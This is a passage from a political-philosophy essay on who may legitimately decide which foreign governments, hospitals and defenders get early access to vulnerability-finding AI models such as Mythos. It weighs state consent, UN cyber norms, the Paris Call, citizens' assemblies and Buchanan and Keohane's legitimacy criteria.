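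On 10 September an EU spokesman confirmed that Anthropic had given ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, access to Mythos 5 and that the agency was testing the model. *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026), an AFP report in The New Indian Express, adds that ENISA already had OpenAI's latest models. The spokesman credited "constructive engagement with Anthropic". But Anthropic's willingness had not been enough in June, and the EU's announcement came 90 days after the American order.

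India negotiated with Anthropic and the US government at the same time. S. Krishnan, the top civil servant in India's information technology ministry, described the talks on 13 July (IANS, *India Seeks Anthropic's Mythos AI for Cybersecurity Boost*, 2026). He named US export restrictions as a hurdle, although the United States had lifted its controls on Anthropic's models two weeks earlier. His remark is consistent with Anthropic's account that it was still settling foreign partners' access with officials. Meanwhile, India's national response team was practising in a "war room" with other models, which Krishnan said had about 60 to 70 per cent of Mythos' capabilities.

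Military alliances have made deals too. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI*, published in November, describes how the company gives NATO's core institutions access to its cybersecurity models through the alliance's communications agency. NATO's members are all in Europe and North America, so the deal involves no government in Africa, Latin America or Asia's largest countries.

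Suppose India reaches a deal. Its government, which more than a billion people can vote out, would have agreed to the terms on which Indian defenders may use the model. This would give Anthropic some authority it lacked before, for instance to withdraw access if an Indian agency breaks those terms. But because India would have agreed only to terms of use, it wouldn't have approved of how Anthropic treats Kenya, or even of how it chooses among Indian applicants.

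It is less clear whether India's agreement would count even for India, since India depends heavily on the party it would be agreeing with. David Hume made the classic version of this objection in 1748, against philosophers who thought that people consent to a government by staying in its territory. He compared such residents to a man carried onto a ship while asleep, who can leave only by jumping into the sea. Staying on board does not show that the man accepts the captain's authority.

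However, need alone does not make consent worthless. A patient who will die without an operation can still validly consent to it. Her consent counts because the surgeon did not cause the illness and is not using it to get something else from her. It would count for much less if the surgeon demanded her house in return, or had arranged for every other surgeon to leave town.

Dependence can distort a deal. Suppose access would save a small country $50 million a year in losses from attacks, and the deal is worth $1 million a year to the company. The country would be better off accepting almost any terms that cost it less than $50 million a year than refusing. It might hand over public data, or promise not to criticise how the company treats neighbouring countries. If other models could provide 65 per cent of the same protection, refusing would cost the country only $17.5 million a year. Its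 agreement would then be better evidence that it found the terms acceptable.

On this view, the EU's consent carries some weight because ENISA could have used OpenAI's models instead. But both suppliers are American, and the US government restricted both in June. A second supplier helps if one company demands tough terms, but it helps much less if the government that both must obey restricts access.

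### Coordination and leverage

Governments could try to become less dependent before they negotiate. In June, Chatham House, a British foreign-policy institute, considered the options for middle powers, meaning countries with some influence that are not superpowers. They could align with the United States or China, offering data, energy or preferential treatment in exchange for access. The institute accepted that this suits some countries but warned that it does not guarantee access to the best models in a crisis, and nine days later the American order cut off allies.

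Chatham House prefers coordination among middle powers, which already share information about AI risks through a loose network that includes the EU, Britain, Kenya and Japan. They could extend this network to share warnings and send rapid response teams across borders. They could also bargain as a bloc, since AI companies want customers' trust and don't want widespread disruption. Switzerland, Singapore or Britain could host private channels for emergencies.

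A bloc would give Kenya a better chance of being heard than it has alone. But the network's members designed it for technical work, and the United States is formally one of them. A bloc also represents only its members, so if Kenya won access for itself through one, Bolivia would be no better off.

Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, put more weight on leverage. Their *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (2026) sorts possible futures by how fast the best AI improves and how far it stays ahead of cheap alternatives. If progress is fast and the gap is large, they expect the United States to restrict its best models further and the world to divide into countries that have access to them and countries that don't. A country could protect itself by controlling something that American AI companies need. The Netherlands is an obvious candidate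 because the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. Phillips-Robins and colleagues think such leverage is valuable in almost every future they consider.

Their advice to governments on how to do well seems sound. Leverage also makes consent more meaningful, because a country that can hit back is freer to refuse. But relying on leverage gives power to countries that own a bottleneck, and owning one has little to do with who would suffer from an attack. Kenya and Bolivia have no equivalent of ASML, and building one takes a long time. Taiwan's investment in semiconductors, one of the successes they mention, dates from the early 1980s.

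### Norms that states have already accepted

Deals between two governments leave out everyone else, so a general agreement looks more promising. States have already agreed on some rules about software flaws. In 2015 a UN group of experts from 20 governments, including the United States, China, Russia and Kenya, adopted eleven norms for the use of information and communications technologies (ICTs), three of which are relevant to early access. The General Assembly then called on all states to be guided by the norms.

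| States should ... | Consequence for early access |
|---|---|
| "encourage responsible reporting of ICT vulnerabilities" and "share associated information on available remedies" | Supports reporting flaws to maintainers and making patches available abroad |
| "not knowingly allow their territory to be used for internationally wrongful acts using ICTs" | Supports acting against attackers who use AI models from a state's territory |
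| "seek to prevent the proliferation of malicious ICT tools and techniques" | Supports keeping models that write exploits away from attackers |

The norms are voluntary and non-binding, and the experts wrote them more than a decade before Mythos Preview. They cover sharing information about flaws and remedies, but not sharing tools that find flaws. Refusing such a tool to a foreign hospital is not an internationally wrongful act, so the norm about territory does not help the hospital. The norm against proliferation even gives an allocator a reason to be strict about access.

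The norm on reporting is more useful. Every government has accepted, at least on paper, that information about remedies should be shared. An allocator could therefore require recipients to report flaws in foreign products and publish their patches everywhere, and could say it was following a policy that governments had endorsed. China's rule restricting what companies may share overseas fits badly with this norm, as does the practice, in the United States and elsewhere, of keeping some flaws secret for spying.

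Governments now have a permanent forum for developing these norms, the UN Global Mechanism on ICT security, which held its first substantive session from 20 to 24 July 2026. It replaced a series of temporary groups dating back to 2004, according to EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security*. Its agenda covers threats, norms, international law, measures to build confidence between states, and help for countries with less expertise, according to Digital Watch's *First substantive session of the UN Global Mechanism on cybersecurity*. The UN's disarmament office, UNODA, lists meetings of the mechanism's thematic groups for 7 to 11 December.

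The Mechanism is too slow to choose recipients. It holds one plenary session a year, while an AI company's lead can disappear within three months. It could more realistically set general rules, such as a norm against sorting defenders by nationality, but even that would need consensus. Global Partners Digital (2026), a digital rights group, warns that treating consensus as unanimity could slow the Mechanism and weaken its results. Governments also disagree about what they want from it. Russia pressed for legally binding agreements at the July session, according to namib.online's *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026).

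### The Paris Call and its missing signers

The United States, the most important government for early access, has been openly hostile to global rules on AI. In February 2025 dozens of countries signed a declaration on AI in Paris, with China's support, but the United States and Britain declined, as DW reported. That September Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected "all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control and global governance of AI".

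A smaller group met in Paris on 9 November 2026 and signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) gives the first list of signers, with six governments and ten companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI. A day later, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) added Japan, Sierra Leone and Britain. The nine countries have about 340 million people, or 4 per cent of the world's population, which is roughly as many as the United States.

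The signers accept that no state, company or international organisation can manage the risks alone. They promise common methods for evaluating models, faster sharing of information about serious incidents, and laws that clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage, "including where harm crosses borders". Such laws could eventually help someone abroad harmed by an AI company. The declaration also calls for AI that is "widely available to all", but it has no rule about who should get a powerful model first or how a company should choose.

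*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the declaration, and that the French safety group CeSIA said it lacked teeth. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent did take part in the discussions. The US government's absence matters more for early access than Google's or Meta's, because both companies that chose recipients in 2026 have signed, but the US government, which overrode one of them in June, has not. If it ordered another suspension, the declaration would give the signers no new grounds for complaint.

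At a summit in Barbados on 23 November, two weeks after the Paris meeting, UN Secretary-General António Guterres made a more ambitious request. He urged governments to develop a multilateral framework for AI risks within a year, with credible and independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). He also wanted countries exposed to the technology to have a say in decisions about it, as EconoTimes reported in *UN chief calls for global oversight of artificial intelligence* (2026). Giving those countries a say comes close to the all-affected-interests principle, but applies it to countries instead of people.

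The next day he told the Security Council that the companies that build AI systems must be accountable. In Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026), he compares AI with aviation, medicine and nuclear energy, which people trust because governments hold the makers to account. He pointed to two new UN bodies, a Global Dialogue in which every country has a voice and a scientific panel that provides them all with the same evidence.

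The comparison with aviation is only partly encouraging. Nearly every state belongs to the UN's aviation organisation, and its safety standards work because each government enforces them on its own airlines. A framework for early access would likewise need the US government to enforce it on Anthropic and OpenAI, which Guterres can request but not require. A framework finished in late 2027 would also come after the date by which Anthropic expected many companies to have models like Mythos Preview, though it could still govern newer models.

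The participants in Barbados also proposed shared regional pools of AI chips to give poorer countries a basic level of computing power. People who think the real wrong is that a few Americans have so much more power than everyone else may find this more important than taking part in negotiations. But chips alone would not give a country a model as good as Mythos.

### When a government speaks for its people

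Even if nearly every government signed a treaty on early access, whether that amounted to agreement by their populations would depend on how well the governments represent them. In its 2025 report the V-Dem Institute, a Swedish research group, estimated that 72 per cent of the world's people lived in autocracies. That figure counts India as an autocracy, which is disputed, but the share would be more than half even without India. Bahrain and Norway have both signed the Paris Call, and most people would accept that the signatures bind both states. But Bahrain's king appoints its prime minister, so its signature is much weaker evidence than Norway's of what citizens would accept.

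Elections solve only part of the problem. The accountant in La Paz votes on jobs, crime and prices. She will probably never learn what Bolivia's diplomats said about access to AI models, and she couldn't vote on that question separately if she did. Her consent passes through a president, a minister and a negotiator, and may mean very little by the end. The same is true of most treaties, and people rarely call them illegitimate for this reason, so being this indirect seems to weaken state consent without destroying it.

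A treaty would also reflect unequal bargaining power. A small country that refuses to sign may lose access altogether if the large ones go ahead. The political theorists Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane argued in 2006 that state consent cannot by itself make international institutions legitimate, because weak states have less bargaining power and many governments do not represent their people.

The hardest cases are people whose own state works against them. Governments have used Pegasus, a spyware program that gets into phones through unpatched flaws, against journalists and opposition politicians. A journalist in such a country wants those flaws fixed as soon as possible, while her government may want them left unfixed. If an allocator asks her government which software to examine first, the government may well leave out the software on her phone. If the allocator gives her country's security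 agency early access, the agency may use the model to find new ways into phones like hers. Her government's consent is worse than no consent, because an allocator might mistake it for hers.

An allocator can partly deal with this by considering a government's interests on each question. Even a repressive government usually wants its hospitals and power stations to work, so its advice on which of their systems are critical is probably worth having, unlike its advice on messaging apps.

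### The power to bind an allocator

A strong reply from defenders of state consent is that only states can make an allocator do anything. No patients' association or UN official could have made Anthropic switch off its models, as the Commerce Department did in June. The Paris Call has no penalties, so a company that breaks its promises risks only embarrassment. A company can promise people abroad a hearing and drop the promise when money is short, unless some state is ready to enforce it.

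States other than the United States have some of this power. The EU regulates AI models sold in its market, and OpenAI notes that American companies have signed the EU's code of practice. A foreign government can set conditions on the models that companies offer in its territory, but it would struggle to make a company offer one. Bolivia's market is so small that an American company might leave rather than comply.

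The reply is right about enforcement, but enforcement is different from authority. A court bailiff can make you hand over your car, but whether he has the right to do so depends on the court judgment he is enforcing. States may be the only bodies that can bind an allocator, but their agreement may still be weak evidence of what the accountant in La Paz or the journalist would accept.

Although states cannot themselves provide accountability to people abroad, they could require it of allocators. A treaty, or even a US law, could oblige every allocator to publish its criteria and hear these people's objections, even when their own governments would rather they kept quiet.

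## Seeking authority from the affected people directly

A journalist whose government wants the flaws in her phone left unfixed needs a way to be heard that doesn't depend on that government. An allocator could ask people abroad directly what they think. But it's unclear whether the world's people can act as a single public, or who could speak for them if they can't.

### The missing global demos

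Sceptics about world democracy have the slogan "no global demos, no global democracy". Critics first made this argument about the European Union, which they said could not work as a democracy without a European people whose members felt some sympathy for each other.

Valentini argues in *No Global Demos, No Global Democracy* (2014) that the slogan in the title can mean four different things, partly because "demos" has more than one meaning. The word can mean a group that can govern itself democratically because its members trust each other and agree on some basic principles.

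The slogan might mean that no decision applies to everyone in the world, so a global demos would have nothing to decide. Valentini replies that trade, finance and climate change affect nearly everyone. She adds that even people who think only coercion entitles someone to a say should accept some global decisions. She cites Eric Cavallero, who argues that the international rules on property coerce everyone. Anthropic's power to keep people from its model rests partly on such rules. On this view, people abroad should therefore have a say in the rules, but not necessarily in Anthropic's list.

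The slogan might instead mean that global democracy would not work now, which Valentini accepts. She imagines a democratic world climate body voting that the United States must take in millions of refugees from Bangladesh and the Maldives. The United States would almost certainly refuse. It would probably also reject a world vote that gave Mythos 5 to Chinese power companies.

A third version is that global democracy could never work. Valentini thinks nobody has shown this. Canada and India are stable democracies despite deep internal differences, and political parties help voters who can't follow every issue. She also points out that people in slave-owning societies could not have proved that abolition was feasible, but it was still worth pursuing.

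Finally, global democracy might be possible, but reaching it might do too much harm. If peoples form by resisting tyrants, the world might need a global tyrant before it could become one people. Valentini answers that communities have also united to protect themselves against shared dangers.

She concludes that global democracy is a distant ideal worth moving towards carefully. Mueller (2016) criticises the sceptics more strongly, arguing that they rely on an intuition about what makes a group a people that demands more than legitimacy requires.

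Valentini's concession means no allocator can get a mandate from a world electorate today. But the lack of trust between whole populations is a weaker objection to smaller bodies, because a hundred people from different countries only need to trust each other enough to work together for a few weeks.

### Representation without elections

The political theorist Terry Macdonald proposed another approach in her book *Global Stakeholder Democracy* (2008). According to *We the stakeholders* (Brandi, 2009), Macdonald calls power "public", whoever holds it, when it restricts a group's autonomy in problematic ways. She argues that the people in that group are its stakeholders and should control it democratically. She wrote mainly about non-governmental organisations (NGOs) but thought her framework could also apply to multinational companies.

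Stakeholders would act through representatives. Macdonald thinks stakeholders can control representatives without electing them, if they can authorise them and hold them to account. To authorise representatives, stakeholders set their tasks (delegation) and give them the means to carry those tasks out (empowerment). To hold them to account, stakeholders must be able to see what they do (transparency) and weaken them if unhappy with them (disempowerment).

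Suppose a federation of patients' groups wanted to represent people who depend on hospital software in East Africa. The table applies Macdonald's four elements to the federation and to the allocator it deals with.

| Element | The patients' federation | The allocator |
|---|---|---|
| Delegation | Member groups let it negotiate about hospital software and nothing else | Representatives agree which choices the allocator may make alone |
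| Empowerment | Members and donors give it money and technical staff | The allocator already has the model |
| Transparency | It publishes what it asked for and what it got | The allocator publishes its criteria and results |
| Disempowerment | Members can leave or replace its leaders | Representatives can take back control of the criteria, if the allocator has agreed to this |

The proposal works better for the federation than for the allocator. An NGO loses power if its donors stop paying. Anthropic would still have its model if every patient in East Africa objected, so the patients could disempower it only if it had bound itself beforehand. It is also debatable whether turning down an applicant restricts the autonomy of its patients. Brandi suggests that a lack of institutions might also restrict people's autonomy, which would help the patients' case.

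Brandi raises several practical problems. Representatives with incompatible interests may never agree, and Macdonald would then pass the decision to states. The journalist's own government could then make the final decision on the issues that matter most to her. Groups with more money and education would also find it easier to take part. And an NGO's donors may care about different things from the people it represents, which would be a particular problem if the donor were the allocator.

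### The Global Assembly of 2021

A civil-society group has already tried to bring together a representative sample of the world's population. The Global Assembly on the Climate and Ecological Crisis convened 100 people, mostly online, to discuss how humanity could address the crisis "in a fair and effective way".

*Global Assembly on the Climate and Ecological Crisis* (Curato, Chalaye and colleagues, 2023) describes how the organisers chose the assembly's members. A computer picked 100 points on the map at random, favouring densely populated places. The points fell in 49 countries, with 18 each in China and India and 5 in the United States. A local organisation near each point then recruited four to six candidates. A second lottery chose one person per point from the resulting pool of 675, so that the group roughly matched the world's population in gender, age, education and attitudes to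 climate change. About a third had never been to school or had left before they were 12.

The second stage was less random than the first. Recruiters were supposed to have no close connection to the candidates, but some asked friends and acquaintances. One recruiter in Latin America said that approaching strangers in the street was too dangerous. The first lottery also missed many of the places climate change has hit hardest, including Haiti and the Pacific islands.

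Members spent 68 hours over 11 weeks listening to experts and discussing what they heard. Curato and colleagues found that members learned a lot but deliberated less than the organisers had hoped. Many treated the facilitators as teachers, and because the experts' talks were recorded, members had little chance to ask the experts questions. The evaluators found no fundamental criticism of capitalism in the discussions they analysed, possibly because of how a committee of experts had framed the evidence.

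The assembly's members wrote a declaration and presented it at COP26, the UN climate conference in Glasgow, but they could not bind any government. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2023), the organisers wanted to build citizens' power independently of institutions. An evaluation by Curato and colleagues found that the assembly had inspired members to act on climate change, but that influencing the negotiations was difficult. The evaluation's criticisms are more credible because Curato had chaired one of the assembly's advisory committees.

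Another global assembly, on climate and food security, had completed its transnational discussions by March 2026, according to Connected by Data's *How can the voices of affected communities be placed more central* (2026).

### Global Dialogues and other exercises on AI

The Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that gathers public input on AI, uses a cheaper method. In its Global Dialogues, people from many countries join online sessions of 15 to 60 minutes, answer questions and respond to each other's views. The first pilot had 1,200 participants from 68 countries, who answered forty questions in eight languages about scenarios, values and cultural preferences. The organisation's *2024 Annual Report* puts the cost of a global assembly at more than $10 million and describes the pilot as 10 to 100 times cheaper than traditional methods.

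Participants come from Prolific, a company that recruits people for online studies. Prolific's *Case Studies* explains that each region's share of the sample matches its share of the world's population. Where participants are hard to find, anyone in the region can join, first come, first served. A region can therefore have the right number of participants even if most of them come from one or two well-connected countries.

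Nobody has to follow the results of the Collective Intelligence Project's *Global Dialogues*, but it invites organisations to become "committed audiences" by promising to take public views into account. OpenAI, Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute made this promise for an earlier series of assemblies in 2023 and 2024. The sixth round of Global Dialogues asked how AI agents should act on people's behalf. The Collective Intelligence Project's *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)* reports that the round's findings are informing a deliberative forum run by Stanford University with companies including Meta and PayPal.

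There doesn't seem to have been a citizens' assembly on who should get AI tools that find software flaws. Society Speaks' *How should countries work together on AI and cybersecurity* is an open online vote on a related question, but such a vote only reaches people who happen to find it, and it binds nobody. Other discussions have mainly involved experts and officials. Digital Watch's *AI Meets Cybersecurity Trust Governance & Global Security* (2026) summarises a panel at an AI summit in India in February, with speakers from government, civil society and technology organisations. France and the Paris Peace Forum also convened a roundtable alongside the first session of the UN Global Mechanism. United Nations' *Navigating the Challenges of AI in Cyberspace* gives the roundtable's aim as "fair benefit-sharing of AI in cybersecurity", which is close to the question of early access, but the discussion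 focused on what states need.

Citizens' assemblies on AI are easier to connect to a decision when they are local. In Snohomish County, in the US state of Washington, 40 randomly chosen residents spent three weekends discussing how their local government should use AI. They approved 35 recommendations, according to New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI*. The recommendations are only advice, but the county asked for them and can carry them out. The world's software users have no equivalent body that could ask for their recommendations and carry them out.

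### Surveys of Americans and of Claude users

Anthropic has collected far more opinions than any of these assemblies. *Results from the first Anthropic Public Record* (2026) covers an online survey of 51,993 Americans about their hopes and fears for AI and who should control it. The polling company YouGov ran the survey in November and December 2025 and weighted the answers to match the US population aged 16 and over.

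Fifteen per cent said they trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, the lowest figure for any institution in the survey. The federal government and international bodies each got 20 per cent, and independent experts got 43 per cent. The fieldwork ended four months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so people may feel differently about Anthropic choosing defenders. Still, the result is no evidence that the American public has endorsed Anthropic's power to choose, and nobody abroad took part.

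Anthropic has also used an AI interviewer to ask about 81,000 users of its Claude models, in 159 countries and 70 languages, for their views on AI. The sample covers most of the world's countries but leaves out people who don't use Claude. A woman in Kano may depend on software that Anthropic could help repair, even if she has never heard of the company. The nurse in Chengdu probably had no chance to take part, because Anthropic does not sell its services in China.

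The American survey gives a reason to expect AI users' views to differ from other people's. About 6 per cent of respondents used AI every day both at work and at home. They worried less than the general public about every harm the survey listed and trusted every institution more, including AI companies.

A larger sample of users would not solve the problem. Suppose a country has 10 million people, of whom 300,000 use Claude. If 60 per cent of users and 20 per cent of everyone else would let Anthropic choose defenders, about 21 per cent of the population would. A survey of every user would put support at 60 per cent, while a random sample of 1,000 people from the whole country would usually come within 3 percentage points of the true figure.

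Even a perfect survey would measure opinion, which is different from authorisation. A woman does not become mayor because 70 per cent of a city's residents tell a pollster they want her to. People who authorise someone know that they are handing over power and can normally limit it or take it back, whereas Anthropic's respondents did none of these things.

Surveys can still help an allocator find out what worries people. In *Inviting hard questions* (2026), Anthropic also asked the public for their hardest questions about AI and promised to report what it does about them. That gives people some influence over what Anthropic pays attention to, but Anthropic decides how to respond. Polls can also give only broad indications of what the public would think of different proposals, as Frazier notes in *Citizens' Assemblies in AI Governance* (2026).

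### Authority for a panel on access

An allocator that wanted more than opinions could let a panel of people from around the world decide how it should choose recipients. Landemore and Tang (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, call for a worldwide citizens' assembly on the speed of AI development, independent of both AI companies and governments. They argue that evaluators cannot reassure a company's rivals if the company engages them and they judge it by its own risk thresholds. Similarly, people abroad would have little reason to trust a panel on access if Anthropic picked its members and decided what they heard.

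Random selection would not give the panel a mandate either. The Global Assembly's members resembled the world's population, but officially they represented only themselves. A jury is also a small group chosen partly by lot, but its authority comes from the law of a state. No comparable law covers the whole world, so the accountant in La Paz could reasonably say that she never agreed to let 100 strangers speak for her.

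The panel could still give an allocator evidence it lacks about what people abroad accept once they understand the problem, and this evidence would be better than a quick survey's. The panel could also limit the allocator's power if the allocator promised beforehand to adopt its criteria. Connected by Data's *A Citizens Track on AI Governance* proposes a weaker commitment, in which decision-makers create "docking points" where they commit to hear and consider what citizens conclude. Landemore and the philosopher John Tasioulas made a more radical proposal with OpenAI in mind, described by Democracy Without Borders, to replace or supplement a company's appointed board with a worldwide citizens' assembly. But even a company that bound itself completely could not promise that the US government would respect the result.

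A large AI company could afford to hold an assembly. A $10 million assembly would cost a tenth of what Anthropic committed in usage credits to Project Glasswing. Time is a harder constraint. Noema's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* favours worldwide deliberation in person but doubts there is enough time for it. An allocator could use provisional criteria while a panel met, if it was willing to replace those criteria afterwards.

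### Choosing the members

A lottery weighted by population, like the one in 2021, gives people in different countries roughly the same chance of being chosen and makes it hard for anyone to pack the panel. But it can easily miss small countries. Bolivia has about 0.15 per cent of the world's people, so a lottery for 100 places would choose at least one Bolivian only about one time in seven. With 1,000 places, which the Global Assembly's *The Core Assembly* describes as an ambition for future lotteries, the chance would be more than three in four.

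A lottery would also give China about 18 places out of 100. Those members would have as good a claim to a place as anyone else, but they might be afraid to contradict their government. Recruiters for the Global Assembly found it difficult to approach people in authoritarian countries about a political event. Secret ballots would help, but they would not conceal what members say in discussion.

Reserving seats for people with a lot at stake would deal with the problem of small countries. For example, 60 members might come from a worldwide lottery and 40 from places that depend heavily on software no recipient examines. The second group could not outvote the first, but the panel would be sure to hear from it. Someone other than the allocator should decide which places qualify, because the answer would depend on which software the allocator had neglected.

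Patients' groups, software maintainers and national response teams could also nominate members. Their nominees would know which systems matter and would need less training. But many of these groups would want access for themselves or their own members, and most people who rely on software don't belong to any such group. Their nominees might be more useful as witnesses than as members.

### What members may know about unpatched flaws

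Members would judge better if they knew where the unpatched flaws were. A panel might rank hospitals above banks, then change its mind on learning that the banks' software was in a far worse state. But telling 100 people about such flaws is dangerous. If each member independently had a 0.5 per cent chance of leaking a secret, the chance of a leak would be about 39 per cent with 100 members and about 2.5 per cent with five.

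Totals are safer to share than details, but they can still help attackers. If the panel learned that software for dialysis machines had three serious flaws, and only two companies made such software, an attacker who heard the total would know where to look.

The safest option is to work from old cases. The allocator could show panel members flaws that users had already patched, along with the requests for access it received at the time, and ask whom it should have chosen. This would be enough for most questions of principle. But the allocator could choose cases that made its own approach look good. A few members, or experts the panel trusted, could inspect the confidential records and tell the others whether the selection was fair. If they needed an American security clearance, however, the US government could decide who inspected the records on behalf of people abroad.

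Members also need to question the experts who explain the evidence, and the experience of 2021 suggests that recorded talks are a poor substitute. Critics of the allocator should help choose the experts, because people who select the evidence can narrow the discussion without meaning to.

### Standing criteria or single cases

The panel could rule on each application. Single cases are concrete, so it is easier to see that something is wrong with turning down a particular children's hospital than with a clause about "strategic interests". Ruling on them also leaves the allocator less room to reinterpret vague rules.

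But the panel would have far too many applications to decide. At ten minutes each, it could decide about 400 in the 68 hours that the Global Assembly met, so 200,000 applications would need about 490 such assemblies. Anthropic aims to decide on the simplest applications within two days, and defenders responding to an attack may not be able to wait even that long. Applications also contain details of an organisation's weaknesses, which it would not want to share with 100 strangers.

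Having the panel set standing criteria avoids most of these problems. The panel could decide whether nationality should count, or how to weigh a small country's only hospital system against an office program with 100 million users. Members would not need to know about any unpatched flaw, and the same criteria could apply to later models. But the allocator would still apply the criteria, and could interpret a phrase such as "credible defenders" to suit itself.

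A panel could therefore set the criteria first and review some of the decisions later. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* suggests that assemblies could set limits in advance for officials who have to act quickly, and review afterwards whether institutions acted legitimately. The panel could review a random sample of decisions instead of all of them. If the allocator had broken the criteria in one refusal out of ten, a random sample of 30 refusals would include at least one that broke them about 96 per cent of the time.

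## Judging an allocator that outsiders never authorised

No worldwide panel has set criteria for early access and no treaty covers it, but allocators still choose recipients. People abroad therefore need a way to judge a decision-maker they never authorised. They may find that it has some right to decide, even though they had no vote.

Many bodies have this kind of right. Hardly any internet users have voted for the registries that hand out internet addresses, but network operators follow the registries' decisions because someone has to keep a list so that two networks don't use the same address, and because the registries publish their rules. If a registry started giving addresses to its friends, operators would have good reason to want a different registry.

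### Between state consent and a world vote

*The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (Buchanan and Keohane, 2006) proposes a standard of legitimacy for organisations such as the World Trade Organization (WTO) and the International Monetary Fund (IMF). It defines legitimacy as a right to rule. An organisation's officials must be morally justified in making rules and penalising those who break them. Other people must also have a reason to comply with the rules, or at least not to obstruct them, that doesn't depend on whether each rule is a good one. For example, a footballer has such a reason to accept a referee's decision even when she thinks it is wrong.

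Anthropic gives most people abroad no rules to follow, so the practical question for them is whether to cooperate with its programme or work against it. A maintainer in Brazil might have to decide how to treat a flaw report from a recipient of the tools, and a government might have to decide whether to press Anthropic for a better list of recipients or try to end its control over the tools. If an allocator is legitimate but flawed, the right response is usually to press for reform.

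Buchanan and Keohane argue that an organisation can be legitimate without being fully just. People disagree about what justice requires, so an organisation that had to be perfectly just would never win enough support to work. Making the world more just also requires organisations that work.

They think state consent alone is too weak a standard, because many governments don't represent their people and weak states often have no practical choice but to agree. Requiring every state to agree would also give tyrannies a veto. Even the consent of democracies isn't enough. Democracies tend to be rich, and their governments answer to their own voters, so an organisation that answered only to those governments might serve the world's poorest people badly.

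Requiring a world vote would be too strict a test of an allocator's legitimacy. Buchanan and Keohane, like Valentini, think the conditions for global democracy don't exist yet. They add that democracy needs a free press and checks on officials as well as elections. If only a world democracy could confer legitimacy, no international organisation would be legitimate for the foreseeable future.

### Buchanan and Keohane's criteria

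The first criterion is minimal moral acceptability, which requires that an organisation not persist in serious injustices, above all violations of the least disputed human rights, such as physical security and subsistence. An allocator would fail this criterion if it kept supplying a security agency after learning that the agency used the model against journalists.

Turning down a hospital is different, even though patients' safety is at stake. Buchanan and Keohane warn against "duty dumping", or assuming that an organisation has a duty just because it has the resources and nobody else is acting. Someone who accuses Anthropic of injustice for refusing a Kenyan hospital would first have to show that the company owed the hospital access.

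An organisation must also provide benefits that people couldn't otherwise get, and its record must compare reasonably well with what a feasible alternative would achieve. Suppose an allocator's current list prevents 100 serious attacks a year, and a list with 30 more foreign suppliers would prevent 160 at little extra risk. The current list is far better than none, but the allocator needs a reason for not adopting the longer one. The measured rise in recipients' disclosures doesn't show which list is better, because it comes from comparing firms that have access with firms that don't.

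For Buchanan and Keohane, an organisation's legitimacy comes into question when a significantly better alternative could be adopted without too much difficulty, though they don't require the best possible results. If the organisation refuses to improve, its leaders are probably either incompetent or not very serious about the benefits they promised.

Institutional integrity means that an organisation's practice roughly matches its stated goals and procedures. Buchanan and Keohane's examples of failure include the UN's Oil-for-Food programme, which let Iraq sell oil to pay for food while under sanctions. More than half of the companies involved paid illegal surcharges or kickbacks. They also cite research showing that in the 1990s the IMF enforced its lending conditions less strictly on countries with rich and powerful patrons.

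Early access creates a similar temptation, because Anthropic earns money from the organisations it approves. In April Anthropic planned to charge Glasswing participants $25 per million input tokens (pieces of words) and $125 per million output tokens once their free credits ran out. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, warns that the commercial incentives of gatekeeper firms may not match public aims. If Anthropic admitted large customers ahead of applicants who protected more people, the programme would fail on integrity. Outsiders would find this hard to check because the list of participants is mostly secret.

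The June directive raises a different worry about integrity. Officials said they feared misuse of Anthropic's models, but Anthropic said in a June statement that other public models could find the same flaws. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) noted it was unclear why the government had singled out Anthropic.

Anthropic and the US government were already in a dispute. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report, says that Anthropic had refused to let the US military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and that the government had retaliated by putting the company on a national security blacklist. The directive fails on integrity if officials used it to continue that dispute, but it may pass if they acted on the security risk.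 The government published too little for outsiders to tell which.

Buchanan and Keohane also presume that an organisation is illegitimate without the continuing consent of democratic states that respect their citizens' rights. They allow exceptions, since a democracy fighting an unjust war shouldn't have a veto over an organisation that exists to prevent such wars. No group of democracies has agreed that Anthropic, OpenAI or the Commerce Department should choose defenders for everyone. Some governments have negotiated their own access, which is a narrower kind of agreement. All three allocators therefore start with a strong presumption against them.

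The last requirement is openness to outside challenge. An organisation must justify its most controversial policies in public and give outsiders the information to test those justifications. Buchanan and Keohane compare a secretive organisation to someone selling a used car who won't let a mechanic look at it. The organisation must also be willing to revise its goals, and even its view of whom it should answer to. Outsiders can rarely check the other criteria directly. For example, they would find it hard to tell whether a different list of recipients would have prevented more attacks, but they can easily see whether an allocator releases the figures needed to answer that question.

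An organisation's claim to legitimacy gets stronger as it meets more of these criteria, and meets them more fully. One that falls short on some could still be legitimate if there was no acceptable alternative, the situation without it was bad enough, and it had the means and the will to improve. Anthropic could have made that case in April, when it expected attackers to get similar models soon and had little time to set up anything better. The case gets weaker as other companies catch up and the emergency response becomes a standing programme.

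Buchanan and Keohane meant their 2006 standard for intergovernmental organisations, and a company might need a different one. Bernstein (2011), in *Legitimacy in intergovernmental and non-state global governance*, argues that what counts as legitimate depends partly on the communities whose acceptance an institution needs. Keohane later adapted the 2006 standard to places that lack both strong government and a genuine democratic public. People abroad are in much the same position towards an allocator. Openness matters more for a company such as Anthropic, because foreign governments can't change its rules the way member states can change those of the WTO, which they created.

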